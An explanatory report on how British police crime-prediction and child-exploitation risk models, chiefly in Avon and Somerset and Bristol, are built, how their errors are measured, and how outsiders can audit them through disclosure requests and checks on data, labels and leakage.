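# How reliable police crime-prediction and risk-assessment models are, and how to audit them

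## How police prediction models work and how their errors are counted

Police prediction models are statistical tools that use past records to estimate where crime will happen, or who will commit it, suffer it or come to some other harm. Most produce a risk score, a number used to rank people, cases or places by the estimated likelihood of a specified outcome. Officers use the ranking to choose which offender to visit, which report to review first or where to send a patrol. They also fill in scored questionnaires by hand for much the same purpose.

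British police forces began using prediction models in the 2010s, as their budgets shrank. The BBC's *Apps cut crime in Avon and Somerset, claims police chief* reports that Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol and the surrounding part of south-west England, lost £78 million and 655 officers after 2010, and that the Police Foundation, a think tank, judged the force well ahead of many others in predictive software. According to the force's *Data science* page, it has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013. In June 2026 the journalists Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, identified at least 23 separate models and reported on performance data for 13.

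### Places, offenders, victims and vulnerable people

A place-based model forecasts how much crime of a given type to expect in an area over a coming period. Kent Police, the first UK force to test the technology, used software from the American firm PredPol and later cancelled the contract. Wilding and Burgess report that the force said it had been "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime. In *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018), a Cardiff University study of scoring in British public services, Avon and Somerset police staff describe a simpler version, in which analysts compared each day's burglaries with the level they would normally expect. A bad forecast of this kind wastes patrol time and brings extra police to a street that did not need them, but it does not identify any individual.

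Person-based models score individuals. Some rank people by how likely they are to offend. The force's Offender Management App held scores for about 250,000 people in 2018, one of its coordinators told Dencik and colleagues. Others rank people by how likely they are to become victims, for instance of domestic abuse. Vulnerability models cover a wider set of harms, including some that may involve no crime, such as a child going missing. The force uses offender records for its offender models and victim data for its victim and vulnerability models, so the same person can get quite different scores from the two kinds.

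One police team may work from several of these lists. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) examined Operation Topaz, the child sexual exploitation team at Avon and Somerset Police. The force scored suspects with a system called TRAP and used it to produce a weekly list of offenders, which it sent to partner agencies. A separate weekly list of children at heightened risk came from Bristol City Council's Think Family Database, which combined 35 datasets on children. In June 2020, that list and the related police flags covered more than 1,000 children in the force area.

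Two British terms recur in these models. Antisocial behaviour, in the law of England and Wales, is conduct that causes or is likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress. It includes rowdy groups, persistent noise and harassing a neighbour, and much of it is not a crime. Police call it "personal" when it targets a particular individual or group. A missing episode is one report that a person's whereabouts are unknown, and it lasts until police or family find the person, so a child who runs away twenty times can account for twenty episodes. Avon and Somerset's vulnerability score uses both measures. A manager described it to Dencik and colleagues as a percentage built from past victimisation, personal antisocial behaviour and missing incidents. The coordinator thought it less accurate than the offender score.

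### Questionnaires, index scores and fitted models

The most familiar British questionnaire is DASH, which many forces use in domestic abuse cases. An officer asks the victim a fixed set of questions and then assigns a risk grade. Practitioners chose questions that seemed to matter, and nobody calculated from past cases how much each answer should count. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police call DASH "a great data gathering tool" but say its designers built it as a list of factors, not to make predictions. The two forces have therefore worked on DARAT, a model fitted to data, whose grade would go to a supervising officer. Their published description dates from development, before any officer relied on the model.

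An index score is partly like a questionnaire and partly like a fitted model. A computer adds it up from existing records, but an analyst decides which factors earn points and how many. In *Predicting Harm Contextual Safeguarding*, a set of slides on Bristol's tools, Cooke (2020) classed the child criminal exploitation report as "index scored rather than predictive" and the child sexual exploitation model as a mixture of both methods.

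A fitted model's weights come from past cases. The developer must specify an outcome label, the recorded event that the model is to predict, and an algorithm searches for the combination of variables that best separates cases with that outcome from cases without it. An auditor can then test the model's predictions against the same outcome. An index or a questionnaire may have no stated outcome, so an auditor must choose which later events should count before comparing its scores with them.

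### From a police record to an officer's decision

An offender model starts with an officer recording a crime and linking a named person to it as the offender. That person need not have been convicted. The coordinator who spoke to Dencik and colleagues gave the example of someone who scores high because of an old link to a murder inquiry, even though detectives had eliminated that person from it.

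Software then converts the entries into variables. Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, lists all 91 variables in the model for violence against the person. Each variable counts the offences of one type linked to one person as offender in one window of time. For example, Offender_Robbery_03M_06M counts robberies from three to six months ago. The variables cover 13 offence types, including burglary, theft, drug offences, weapons possession and domestic abuse, with seven windows for each type. Four windows cover the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and the other three run from 3 to 6, 6 to 12 and 12 to 24 months ago.

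Take an invented man whom police have linked to one burglary two months ago and two assaults nine months ago. The burglary adds 1 to all four windows that end at the present. The assaults add 2 to the windows reaching back 12 and 24 months and to the one from 6 to 12 months. Seven of his 91 variables are above zero and the other 84 are blank. (If the assaults were domestic, the domestic abuse counts may rise as well.)

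The windows overlap, so 39 of the 91 variables are sums of the other 52 and add no new information. The six-month count, for example, is the count for the last three months plus the count for the three before that, and the 12- and 24-month totals work the same way. The overlap lets a model respond either to a recent burst of offending or to a long total. But in a simple regression, many different sets of weights would give identical scores, so an auditor would learn little from the weight on any single window.

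The list has no variable for age, employment, convictions or intelligence reports. An inspector complained to Dencik and colleagues that a relationship breakdown could push someone back into offending but would never reach the software, because police log it as intelligence, not as a crime. West Midlands Police included intelligence in its model for integrated offender management (the joint supervision of persistent offenders by police and other agencies). The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *IOM Model Answers* (2019) describes variables drawn mostly from criminal history, but also from a person's position in criminal networks and mentions in intelligence logs.

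The Avon and Somerset violence model uses only data from the past 24 months. The Offender Management App seems to have the same cut-off. Wilding and Burgess report that the force told John Pegram, a Bristol campaigner with a conviction for assault after a 2017 protest, that he had a profile on the app but no score because it had not linked him to any offence in the past two years.

To fit the model, the developer next picks a past date, calculates each person's variables as of that date, and notes who had the outcome in the period that followed. Avon and Somerset Police mainly use decision trees and regression. A decision tree sorts people through a series of splits, such as "two or more violent offences in the last 12 months", until each group has a similar rate of the outcome. A regression multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. The published list of variables for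 the violence model does not specify which method the force used, how far ahead the model predicts, or what score triggers a flag.

West Midlands published more about its model, which codes a person as 1 if they move into a high-harm group and 0 otherwise. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Update of IOM Model* (2020) specifies XGBoost, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. The developers kept the 50 most important variables and trained the model on an "imbalanced" dataset, in which people without the outcome far outnumbered those with it.

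The finished model gives each person a score, and people at Avon and Somerset Police have given conflicting explanations of what theirs means. A former employee told Dencik and colleagues that the score ran from 0 to 100 and showed "the likelihood of offending", which the system then combined with a rating of the harm the person had done before. An inspector understood the percentage in the domestic abuse model as the share of known abusers' characteristics that a person had. The force now says on its website that none of its models calculate a likelihood. Bristol City Council similarly described its sexual exploitation model to IICSA as "mirroring" past victims, not predicting new ones.

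The force's scores are predictions, although the force denies it. Ranking people by their resemblance to past offenders is useful to an officer only if those near the top go on to offend more often than those near the bottom. The force has also tested its models for precision and recall, which only make sense as measures of prediction. The denial is right only in that a score of 80 need not mean an 80% chance of offending. Whether it does is a question of calibration, which needs a separate test.

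Officers then have to decide how far down the ranking to act. In Avon and Somerset's scheme for prolific thieves and burglars, a specialist team managed "red" offenders and neighbourhood officers managed "amber" ones. When someone did well enough to move from red to amber, the team looked through the high scorers for a replacement. For domestic abuse, staff used the model to pick out the 15 people most at risk of committing a serious offence.

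Formally, a person makes the final decision. Avon and Somerset Police state that an officer finalises every decision, and West Midlands uses its score as a first filter for offender managers. In practice, the score still influences decisions somewhat. The inspector in the Cardiff study described the worry of passing over a high scorer for someone the team believed was more dangerous, and then having to defend that choice if the high scorer killed someone.

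### Counting the errors

Suppose a police force scores 1,000 people and flags everyone who scores 60 or above. Over the next year, 50 of the 1,000 have a recorded violent offence, so the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 5%. A confusion matrix sorts the 1,000 people by whether the model flagged them and whether they had a recorded violent offence. All the figures here are invented.

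| | Violent offence recorded | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 people as likely to have some outcome, and 50 of the 1,000 have it, including 30 of those flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which is 30 of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged, which is 30 of 50, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged, which is 70 of 950, or 7.4%.

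Readers often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example, the 70 people wrongly flagged are 70% of everyone flagged but only 7.4% of all harmless people. Both figures are correct, so a force that wants to reassure the public can quote 7.4% while a critic quotes 70%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the model classified correctly, is a worse guide than either. It is 91% here, but a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate and miss every violent offender.

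Published results are easier to compare when expressed as recall and precision. IICSA cites a 2020 study by the research body What Works for Children's Social Care, which examined predictive models in four areas. The models missed four in five children at risk and were wrong about six in ten of those they flagged, which is a recall of about 20% and a precision of about 40%. Cooke gave a recall of 92% and a precision of 83% for Bristol's model of sexual exploitation. A gap this wide probably doesn't reflect the models' quality alone. Bristol built its model around children whom a charity's exploitation service had already accepted, and finding children who resemble known cases is easier than finding those whom no service has yet noticed.

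### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the score above which the model flags a case. Nothing in the data fixes it. With the same 1,000 people and the same scores, a force could have set it at 40 or at 80:

| Threshold | People flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 42 | 208 | 8 | 17% | 84% | 21.9% |
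| 60 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 7.4% |
| 80 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 50% | 30% | 1.6% |

Lowering the same model's threshold from 60 to 40 finds 12 more of the people who will offend but adds 138 false alarms. Raising it to 80 instead removes 55 false alarms but misses 15 more offenders. A force can usually raise precision by flagging fewer people, so a precision figure is of little use without the recall.

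In a ranked list, staff capacity sets the threshold instead of a fixed score. If a team can manage 15 people and 50 will offend, recall cannot exceed 30% even with perfect predictions. The cut-off score also changes as other people's scores change, so someone can drop off the list without any change in their own record.

The base rate limits precision too. The relation is:

Precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

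A UK government project on serious violence found base rates of 4.5% for men and 1.9% for women on probation. With these base rates and the recall and false positive rate from the threshold of 60, the formula gives a precision of about 28% for men and 14% for women. The model would distinguish the two kinds of case equally well in each group, yet six in seven of the flagged women would be false alarms. Predictions of serious violence normally have low precision because it is rare even among people with criminal records.

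### What the errors cost

A wrong flag can bring police attention to someone who was not going to offend. If the model concerns children, a family can face questions about exploitation that isn't happening. Rob Procter, a professor at the University of Warwick who advised on a review of Bristol's models, told Wilding and Burgess that even one false positive has an impact on a family that authorities must consider. A wrong flag is also hard to contest. Pegram asked in early 2024 how the police were using his data, but the force did not confirm that he was on the app until months later, after he had hired solicitors. False alarms also use up staff time. One Bristol worker used to check all 30 names on a list but gradually stopped because it took so long.

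A missed case can end in a death. Bijan Ebrahimi, a disabled Iranian refugee, complained to Avon and Somerset Police repeatedly over seven years before he was beaten to death outside his Bristol flat in 2013. The chief constable, Andy Marsh, later told the BBC that the force's new apps should help to prevent such a case. This was more a hope than a finding. The police already had Ebrahimi's complaints and handled them badly, so a score would have helped only if officers had acted on it. The Bristol Cable, a local news organisation, raised the opposite danger, that children at risk may have "slipped through the net" because agencies relied on a model that staff later judged unfit for use.

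How much harm an error does depends on what happens to the people a model flags. An unneeded offer of family support does less harm than an unneeded police visit. Gary Davies, who ran the Bristol data team, recalled that residents the team consulted accepted their data being used to support them but objected to it being used against them. A threshold low enough for offers of help may be far too low for enforcement, even if both use the same score.

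## Finding out which models exist and how they were built

Before counting a model's errors, an auditor has to confirm that the model exists and find out what it predicts and who uses its scores. The staff who work with it may not know. Elle Pearson, a doctoral researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, has interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff about prediction in Avon and Somerset. At the start, Pearson told Wilding and Burgess, "nobody could tell me what data they had or where it came from". In some cases a single person might be building the models.

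### What an auditor needs for each model

| Item | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide how much error is acceptable |
| Users | Find out whether scores changed any decisions |
| People scored | Calculate the base rate, or notice who is missing |
| Outcome label and time window | Mark a prediction right or wrong |
| Variables | Check for outdated, duplicated or unfair inputs |
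| Training period | Make sure that the test cases played no part in building the model |
| Code and version | Reproduce a score, or tell a change in the model from a change in the data |
| Threshold | Calculate precision, recall or the false positive rate |
| Owner | Get questions answered and faults fixed |
| Impact assessments | Compare the harms the force expected with those that occurred |
| Dates of deployment and withdrawal | Work out which version produced a score, and whether anyone was using it |

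An auditor without the code can still measure a model's accuracy by comparing each score with what happened next, if the force saved the scores with their dates. The auditor needs the code to explain a score or find a programming mistake. A missing outcome label is a more serious gap than missing code, because without the label there is no agreed way to tell a good prediction from a bad one.

What a bad result means can depend on when the model was in use. Wilding and Burgess asked Avon and Somerset Police about a burglary model with years of poor performance scores. The force replied that it had never deployed the model, and that an automated audit had kept running on a file nobody deleted. If so, the poor predictions affected no one, but only a dated deployment record could confirm that the model was never used.

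The same impact assessment can be listed under more than one name, so an auditor who counts names may count it twice. Avon and Somerset Police once listed assessments for both a "Crime & Intelligence App" and a "Crime & Intelligence Qlik App" (Qlik is its dashboard software). The force said in *DPIAs Qlik App* (2024), a response to an information request, that both names referred to one assessment.

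### The two Bristol exploitation models

Insight Bristol, a joint team of council and police staff, began work in 2015 on the Think Family Database, which combines records on local families from social care, schools, housing, youth justice, the benefits system, the NHS and the police. Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* puts the database's size at about 55,000 families, while The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* puts it at about 475,000 current and former residents. Neither figure is the number of children the models scored, which an auditor would need.

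The team's model for child sexual exploitation dates from 2016. Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling*, written for residents, describes how the model combined an index score with one from a fitted model. The team first calculated the index score by adding up known risk factors in police data, such as going missing. It then used the wider database to fit a predictive model that looked for children who resembled those key workers had already identified as exploited.

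Barnardo's, a children's charity, supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse. Persistent absence from school and concerns about mental health raised a child's score. The team also looked for social connections to likely victims or perpetrators.

The council says it introduced the second model, for child criminal exploitation, in 2019, but accounts of how it was built conflict. The council and Cooke both describe it as only an index score, built from police data such as drugs intelligence about a young person. The team had not used predictive analytics because there was "not yet a clearly defined group" of criminally exploited children to learn from. But Wilding and Burgess report that the model drew on data from many agencies, including rent arrears and free school meals.

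Both accounts may be right for different dates, since the council's explanation is undated and the team could have added data later. A version history would settle this and show whether the model was ever given an outcome label.

It isn't entirely clear who could see the scores either. The council listed its own safeguarding staff and the police as users of the two exploitation scores. The Bristol Cable found that safeguarding leads in schools could see them too, through an app connected to the database. Social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and police used them to look for potential offenders.

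At first the models were more unhelpful than wrong. Gary Davies, who led the team, told Wilding and Burgess that social workers already knew most of the children with the highest scores. The police then stopped using the council's data because they wanted one method for scoring children across the whole force area, which covers five councils. Talks on sharing data with the other councils stalled, so only the force's own data was available for the whole area. That data included victims and perpetrators of crime but not the school, housing and social care records used for the earlier scores.

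Staff noticed that the results had got worse, with children they expected to see as vulnerable missing from the lists. One employee complained by email that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored below people who had committed burglaries. Another told reviewers that the team knew of girls who were being criminally exploited but "they don't come up". This is roughly what one would expect from police data alone, which contains much more about a persistent burglar than about a child whose problems are known mainly to a school or a social worker.

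Earlier tests of the sexual exploitation model can't be assumed to apply after the switch, because the model then had different inputs and a larger population. This includes the high precision and recall that Cooke reported in 2020, which may have been correct at the time. The model kept its name, so a user might not have realised that it was in effect a new one.

In 2023 the non-profit organisation Social Finance reviewed the database for Bristol City Council and for Somerset Council, which was planning something similar. The reviewers found that the database saved practitioners' time and could lead to "timelier responses", but they called the risk-scoring models its "weakest element". They had planned to test the models themselves but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the variables. Rob Procter, the review's expert adviser, said that the process of building the models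 "was not documented in anything like sufficient detail".

Dated lists of past scores might still have allowed a partial test of accuracy. Reviewers could have compared the children near the top of an old list with those whom social workers later identified as exploited. This comparison would not have explained why a particular child had scored high or low.

The council closed both models in May 2023, according to a disclosure described in The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026). The council had concluded that they were "not fit for operational use". Responses to information requests suggest that neither the council nor the police recorded why they stopped using the models. The review was finished at about the same time, so it may have prompted the closure or only confirmed a decision staff had already made.

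The council's web page mentions the review's praise for the database but not its criticism of the models. The full review, more than 100 pages long, seems to have become public only after the journalists requested it.

Past harm is hard to trace because so little is on record. In 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, warned that the database could flag people in ways that led to indirect discrimination. *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is* (Hurfurt, 2021), written for the campaign group Big Brother Watch, estimates that about 90 children may have been wrongly flagged as at risk of sexual harm. Checking that estimate would require the threshold used to flag children and a dated list of those flagged.

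Davies says any impact was minimal because staff never relied on the scores. "They weren't really using it to support their judgments," Davies told Wilding and Burgess, "because they didn't understand it and they didn't value it." Some evidence supports this. One employee told the reviewers they would not cite the database in a meeting because they doubted its accuracy, and another was uncomfortable using a score whose origin was unclear.

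But staff do not seem to have ignored the scores at first. The worker who gave up checking the 30 names on a list had earlier spent a lot of time on them. In a presentation, Davies (2020) listed "alert practitioners to risk" among the uses of predictive analysis. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, believes the models' use "seriously impacted some young people in the city".

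Davies is probably right about many staff in the last years but too sweeping about the whole period. Researchers could test the claim by matching logs of who opened a score to case notes. If it is true, it also weakens the case for having the models at all, since the team would have spent years processing children's mental health and school records to produce numbers that nobody valued.

### DARAT's public record

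Hampshire and Thames Valley Police have documented DARAT, the domestic abuse model they have been developing, much better. In February 2024 they published a record of it under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government template for describing algorithms in public services. They name a senior officer as owner, a lead data scientist and her company as developer, and the unit responsible.

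They also define a case as high risk if, within the following year, there is a domestic offence on a published list of the most serious types, medium risk if there is some other domestic offence, and standard risk if there is none. One version of the model predicts whether the victim or suspect will be involved in another incident in either role, and the other predicts only whether the suspect will be a suspect again. An inventory should treat them as two models, because testing one version against the other's outcome would give the wrong error rate.

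The developers trained DARAT on incidents from 26 March 2017 to 25 March 2020, took background data from the two years before each incident, and tracked outcomes until March 2021. The main method is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Inputs include the type of incident, any weapon, past offences by and against each person, earlier DASH answers and missing-person episodes.

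An outsider can find possible problems from these dates alone. England's first Covid lockdown began in late March 2020, so every incident from the last of the three training years has a follow-up year that runs at least slightly into the pandemic. For incidents in early 2020, nearly all of the follow-up year does. The forces list the pandemic among more than 40 risks and say that the long training period should help. An auditor could test this by leaving out the final year and seeing whether the results change. No one could have proposed this test for the Bristol models because their training dates weren't available.

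The forces' record is incomplete and inconsistent. It gives the prediction window as a year in one place and "6 or 12 months depending on the model used" in another. The forces had not finalised the data, designed training for officers or decided how anyone could appeal. The equality and algorithmic impact assessments were to come later. The forces also intend to withhold details that might help someone manipulate the score, so an independent auditor would need private access to the code.

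The forces have not updated the record since February 2024, so it doesn't show whether DARAT has moved beyond development. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (August 2025) reports the view of the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, that existing predictive models could not yet replace the risk interview with a victim. This does not rule out DARAT, which its developers intend to run alongside DASH. An auditor should treat DARAT as still in development until either force confirms otherwise.

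Few other police models have such a record. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, requires central government departments to complete one but only encourages other public bodies to do so. In September 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to an information request listed only two police records: DARAT's and one from West Midlands Police on an exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. Neither covered Avon and Somerset's models.

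### What Avon and Somerset says and what it has disclosed

Avon and Somerset Police has published a fair amount about its models, but some of its general statements do not match its answers to specific questions. The force reports 40 to 50 deployed models on its data science page. The journalists identified at least 23, but the two counts are hard to compare because theirs includes some models that the force says it never deployed. An auditor would have to reconcile the counts model by model.

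In June 2026, the force still stated on the same page that it makes exploitation models for Bristol City Council and shares them back, three years after the council had shut them down. Either the page was out of date or the force was still producing something the council no longer used. The force also states that it stopped using SPSS Modeler, a program for building predictive models, in June 2024. Any model built in that program must since have been rebuilt, moved or retired. An auditor should ask which, because a rebuilt model needs testing again.

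The force says a dedicated ethics group reviews "each product and project". A spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised potential ethical issues. That reasoning is circular, since the group's job was to find such issues. The force's separate ethics committee asked in 2016 for caution over bias and for the public to be told how the models worked, but it does not appear to have discussed predictive analytics after 2017.

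The record on impact assessments is more mixed. In a data protection impact assessment, an organisation sets out the risks of using personal data and how it will reduce them. In *Our use of Artificial Intelligence*, Avon and Somerset Police promises these assessments "where required", along with clear ownership and performance checks before and after deployment. The force has released signed assessments for its Offender Management App and several other tools.

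But Avon and Somerset Police had no assessment of its Early Intervention App, which uses the violence model with 91 variables, when someone asked for it in April 2025. It did have an assessment of the offender risk model behind the app, though it was still amending that assessment. The force acknowledged an "oversight", began arranging a separate assessment for the app and restricted the app to a minimal number of users. An assessment of the model can cover how it produces scores, but someone also has to consider who sees those scores in a particular app and what those people may do with them.

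In 2024 the force could find only an unsigned draft for an app about sex workers, although a successor to that app was in use. The process worked as intended for a proposed "Potential Offenders Dashboard". The data protection officer refused to sign the draft assessment because of concerns about the proposed use of data, and the force says it never built the dashboard. An inventory should include such rejected projects because they show which uses of data the force has found unacceptable.

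### What information requests can extract

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for recorded information it holds. Section 1(1) requires the authority to confirm whether it has the information and to supply it unless an exemption applies. Section 10(1) normally gives the authority 20 working days to respond. The authority does not have to carry out a new analysis or recreate a lost document.

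Such requests have produced much of what the public knows about Avon and Somerset's models, including more than 36,000 performance scores. The wording of a request matters. The April 2025 request was for a complete list of the variables in each model that fed into a named app, and the force supplied all 91.

A broader request in September 2025 asked Avon and Somerset Police for its "AI" systems and any evaluations or audits of them. In *Use of AI Technologies* (2026), the force took this to mean standalone products and listed four, including Microsoft Copilot and a tool for redacting video. It said it held no evaluations of them and was not developing or training its own AI models. Yet it had released audit data on its own risk models in July 2025, and its website describes models developed in house and the use of machine learning to forecast demand. The answer about evaluations is defensible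 given the force's narrow reading of the question, but the statement about training its own models is hard to defend on any ordinary meaning of AI.

Something similar happened in February 2026, when a requester asked Avon and Somerset Police whether it used predictive policing technologies and whether it used any of them to support stop and search. The force replied in *Predictive policing technologies, facial recognition and AI* (2026) that it did not use them for stop and search, and referred the requester to its data science page for the rest. A hurried reader could take this as a denial that the force uses such technology at all.

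A requester therefore does better to name the model or app and ask for specific documents: the variable list, the outcome definition, each dated version, performance results and the decision to withdraw it. An answer of "no information held" also needs a follow-up. The force gave that answer when asked which models feed its Community Safety app, which could mean that no models do or that nobody has written down which ones do.

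Authorities usually use exemptions to remove parts of a document and release the rest. Avon and Somerset Police released twelve impact assessments in *DPIAs* (2024), including one on sharing child criminal exploitation data with Bristol. The force removed names, email addresses, file paths and details of data storage, as well as two diagrams that it considered commercially sensitive. An authority can also refuse a request that would cost too much to answer or, on national security grounds, decline to confirm whether it holds any information.

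If an authority does not answer a request properly, the requester can ask it for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator. One person did so after asking Avon and Somerset Police about its Reoffender model. The force had disclosed some information and said it did not hold some of the rest, but it left parts of the request unanswered. In *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (23 July 2025), the Commissioner found breaches of sections 1(1) and 10(1) and ordered the force to respond to the points raised at internal review.

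The Commissioner ruled that the force's reply was incomplete, but did not assess whether the model was accurate or fair. The force could still answer an outstanding point by saying that it held no relevant information or by claiming an exemption. The decision is useful to an auditor mainly because it confirms that a force must respond to every part of a request.

Other authorities have been no easier to question. The RSA's *Artificial intelligence in the police force* reports that every UK force was asked about AI and automated decision systems, but only a small minority would confirm whether they used them for policing decisions. Researchers who questioned English councils concluded in *FoI Responses working paper* (2021) that some councils may avoid or obscure the subject. They had to piece together what was in use from websites and other public material. West Midlands Police was more forthcoming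 in 2025, when it confirmed that it was using four machine learning models and pointed to published ethics papers.

People who want to know their own score need to make a subject access request under data protection law instead, which can be just as slow. Naila, a Bristol mother whose name The Bristol Cable changed, asked the city council for its records on her 14-year-old son after police referred him to social services as at risk of exploitation. The council first wanted the boy to send a letter of consent from his school email account. Naila eventually received some information about the assault that led to the referral, but nothing showing what data about him was on the Think Family Database or the app that schools use.

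## Checking the data, the predicted outcome and the code

Once auditors have a model's variables, code and records, they need to check that these are correct. Mistakes can make a poor model look good, because code that mislabels cases in training may also mislabel the test cases. An error in the training data derailed a national violence model in England in 2020. For seven years, the Dutch probation service used a reoffending tool whose formulas were swapped, until inspectors noticed.

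### Which event counts as an offence

A model built on police data can predict at least four outcomes: a recorded crime, an arrest, a charge or a conviction. Police record a crime when someone reports it or an officer comes across it, often without knowing who did it. Officers can arrest a person on reasonable suspicion. A charge needs enough evidence to take to court, and a conviction needs a guilty plea or guilty verdict. At each step the evidence against the person gets stronger, but more of the people who did offend are missing from the data.

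The outcome a model is trained on affects whom it ranks as the highest risk, as an example with three invented men shows. The first is the suspect in six recorded crimes but has no arrests, because the partner who called the police each time won't give evidence. The second lives on a heavily patrolled estate and has four arrests, none of which led to a charge. The third keeps stealing from a shop with cameras and has three convictions. A model trained on recorded crime would rank people like the first man highest, one trained on arrests would rank people like the second highest, and one trained on convictions would rank people like the third highest.

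Arrests depend heavily on where officers go and whom they stop. Convictions depend less on this, but serious cases can take more than a year to reach a verdict, so a 12-month window would miss many of them. Recorded crime is available sooner but leaves out crimes that victims don't report, and police often have no record of harm to people who go missing.

The choice of outcome can change a result by a factor of three. The National Data Analytics Solution (2020), a Home Office project led by West Midlands Police to build models for several forces, copied the way the force picked people for Guardian, its knife-crime programme. Run on past data, the copy selected 65 people. Within two years, 24 of them committed an offence of "most serious violence", which gives a precision of 37%. Eight did so with a knife, so the precision is 12% if only knife offences count.

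Testing an older tool on outcomes defined for a newer one can also be unfair. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police found that DASH put only 46.83% of domestic abuse cases in the right risk grade, judged by the definitions they had written for DARAT. DASH does predict those outcomes badly, but the figure can't measure how well officers did the task DASH gave them, because DASH has no time limit or exact outcome of its own.

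### Checking the outcome labels

A written definition of the predicted outcome should be exact enough for two people to label any case the same way. The National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) describes a plan to predict who would commit a first offence of most serious violence with a gun or knife within 24 months, with a charge required as proof. This is more precise than most definitions, but a programmer would still have to guess at parts of it, such as whether to count someone who offends in month 23 and is charged in month 26.

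The time window must be the same length for everyone. If a developer looks for any offence since the scoring date, a person scored in 2018 has had years longer to offend than one scored in 2023. An auditor can spot this by plotting the outcome rate against the scoring date. A steady fall towards the most recent dates suggests people scored recently have had less time to offend, or that police have not finished recording their offences.

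Follow-up must also be complete. Someone who died, moved away or went to prison during the follow-up period had less opportunity to offend in the force area, so a clean record doesn't show that they were low risk. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police list imprisonment among DARAT's risks for this reason (police action can change outcomes in other ways too). An auditor should count these people separately and check how much the results depend on them.

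The last check is to read a sample of case files. The DARAT developers included an incident if it had a domestic marker, a completed DASH form, or the word "domestic" or "coercive" in its description. This rule would exclude a real case if the officer misspelled "domestic" and skipped both the marker and the form, and it could wrongly include an incident described as "not domestic". The auditor therefore has to read some of the excluded incidents as well as the included ones.

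The sample of supposed non-offenders is important because even a low error rate in this group can hide a large share of offenders. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 50 had a recorded violent offence and 950 did not. If the label is wrong for 2% of the 950, there are 19 more offenders. The true total is then 69, and more than a quarter of them are missing from the recorded count.

### Leakage, wrong links and blanks

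Leakage occurs when information from after the prediction date gets into a model. Suppose a developer wants to use a domestic incident on 1 March to predict whether the suspect will seriously assault someone within a year. The suspect does so in August, and an officer then adds a "violent" warning to his record. The developer extracts the data the following year and treats the warning as if it had been there in March. The warning appears to predict assaults very well in training, but it is useless in live use because nobody adds it until after the assault.

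Dates can cause the same problem less obviously. If a victim reports a February assault in June, the offence date falls before 1 March, but the police did not know about the assault on 1 March. Avon and Somerset's published variable names, such as Offender_Robbery_03M_06M, do not show whether the force counts back to the date of the offence or the date it was recorded.

To test for leakage, an auditor rebuilds the variables from a backup made on the prediction date, or from entries created before that date, and scores everyone again. If accuracy falls sharply, information recorded later had inflated the original result. A quicker check is to test each variable alone. If one separates offenders from non-offenders almost perfectly, it probably includes the outcome being predicted.

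Wrong or missing links between records can raise or lower a score. If police hold Jon Smith and John Smith as two people when they are one, each record has only part of his history and both scores are too low. His next offence may also go on the lower-scoring record, so the model appears to have missed him. If police merge the records of two different John Smiths, one man is scored on the other's offences as well as his own. An auditor can search for pairs of records with the same date of birth and similar names, then check a sample of them against addresses and custody photographs. The auditor can also look for impossible histories, such as one man in custody at two police stations at the same time.

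Software that counts blank answers as "no" can underestimate a victim's risk. Suppose that on 1,000 DASH forms, 100 victims answered yes to a question about strangulation, 600 answered no and 300 have no answer recorded. Serious violence follows in 12% of the "yes" cases, 3% of the "no" cases and 7% of the blanks. If the software counts the blanks as "no", the combined group has a rate of 4.3%, which understates the risk to the 300 victims with no recorded answer. Auditors can check for this by counting the blanks separately and comparing their outcome rate with that of the recorded "no" answers.

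Discarding incomplete variables avoids this error but can also remove useful information. If police ask a question only when they are already worried, the presence of an answer may itself be informative. The National Data Analytics Solution removed any variable with a high proportion of blanks before it trained its violence model.

### When predictions create their own data

A model can distort its data even if every record is accurate. In a place-based model, the feedback loop works like this:

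1. The model ranks areas by their past recorded crime.
2. The force sends extra patrols to the area at the top.
3. Officers there find and record offences that nobody would have reported, such as drug possession.
4. The developer retrains the model on data that include these new records.
5. The area's predicted crime rises, and the patrols return.

Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 12 records and B with 10. The force sends its patrol to A every week, and officers find five offences each time. After four weeks, A has 32 records and B still has 10. The model's prediction about A seems correct, but a patrol in B would have found just as many offences.

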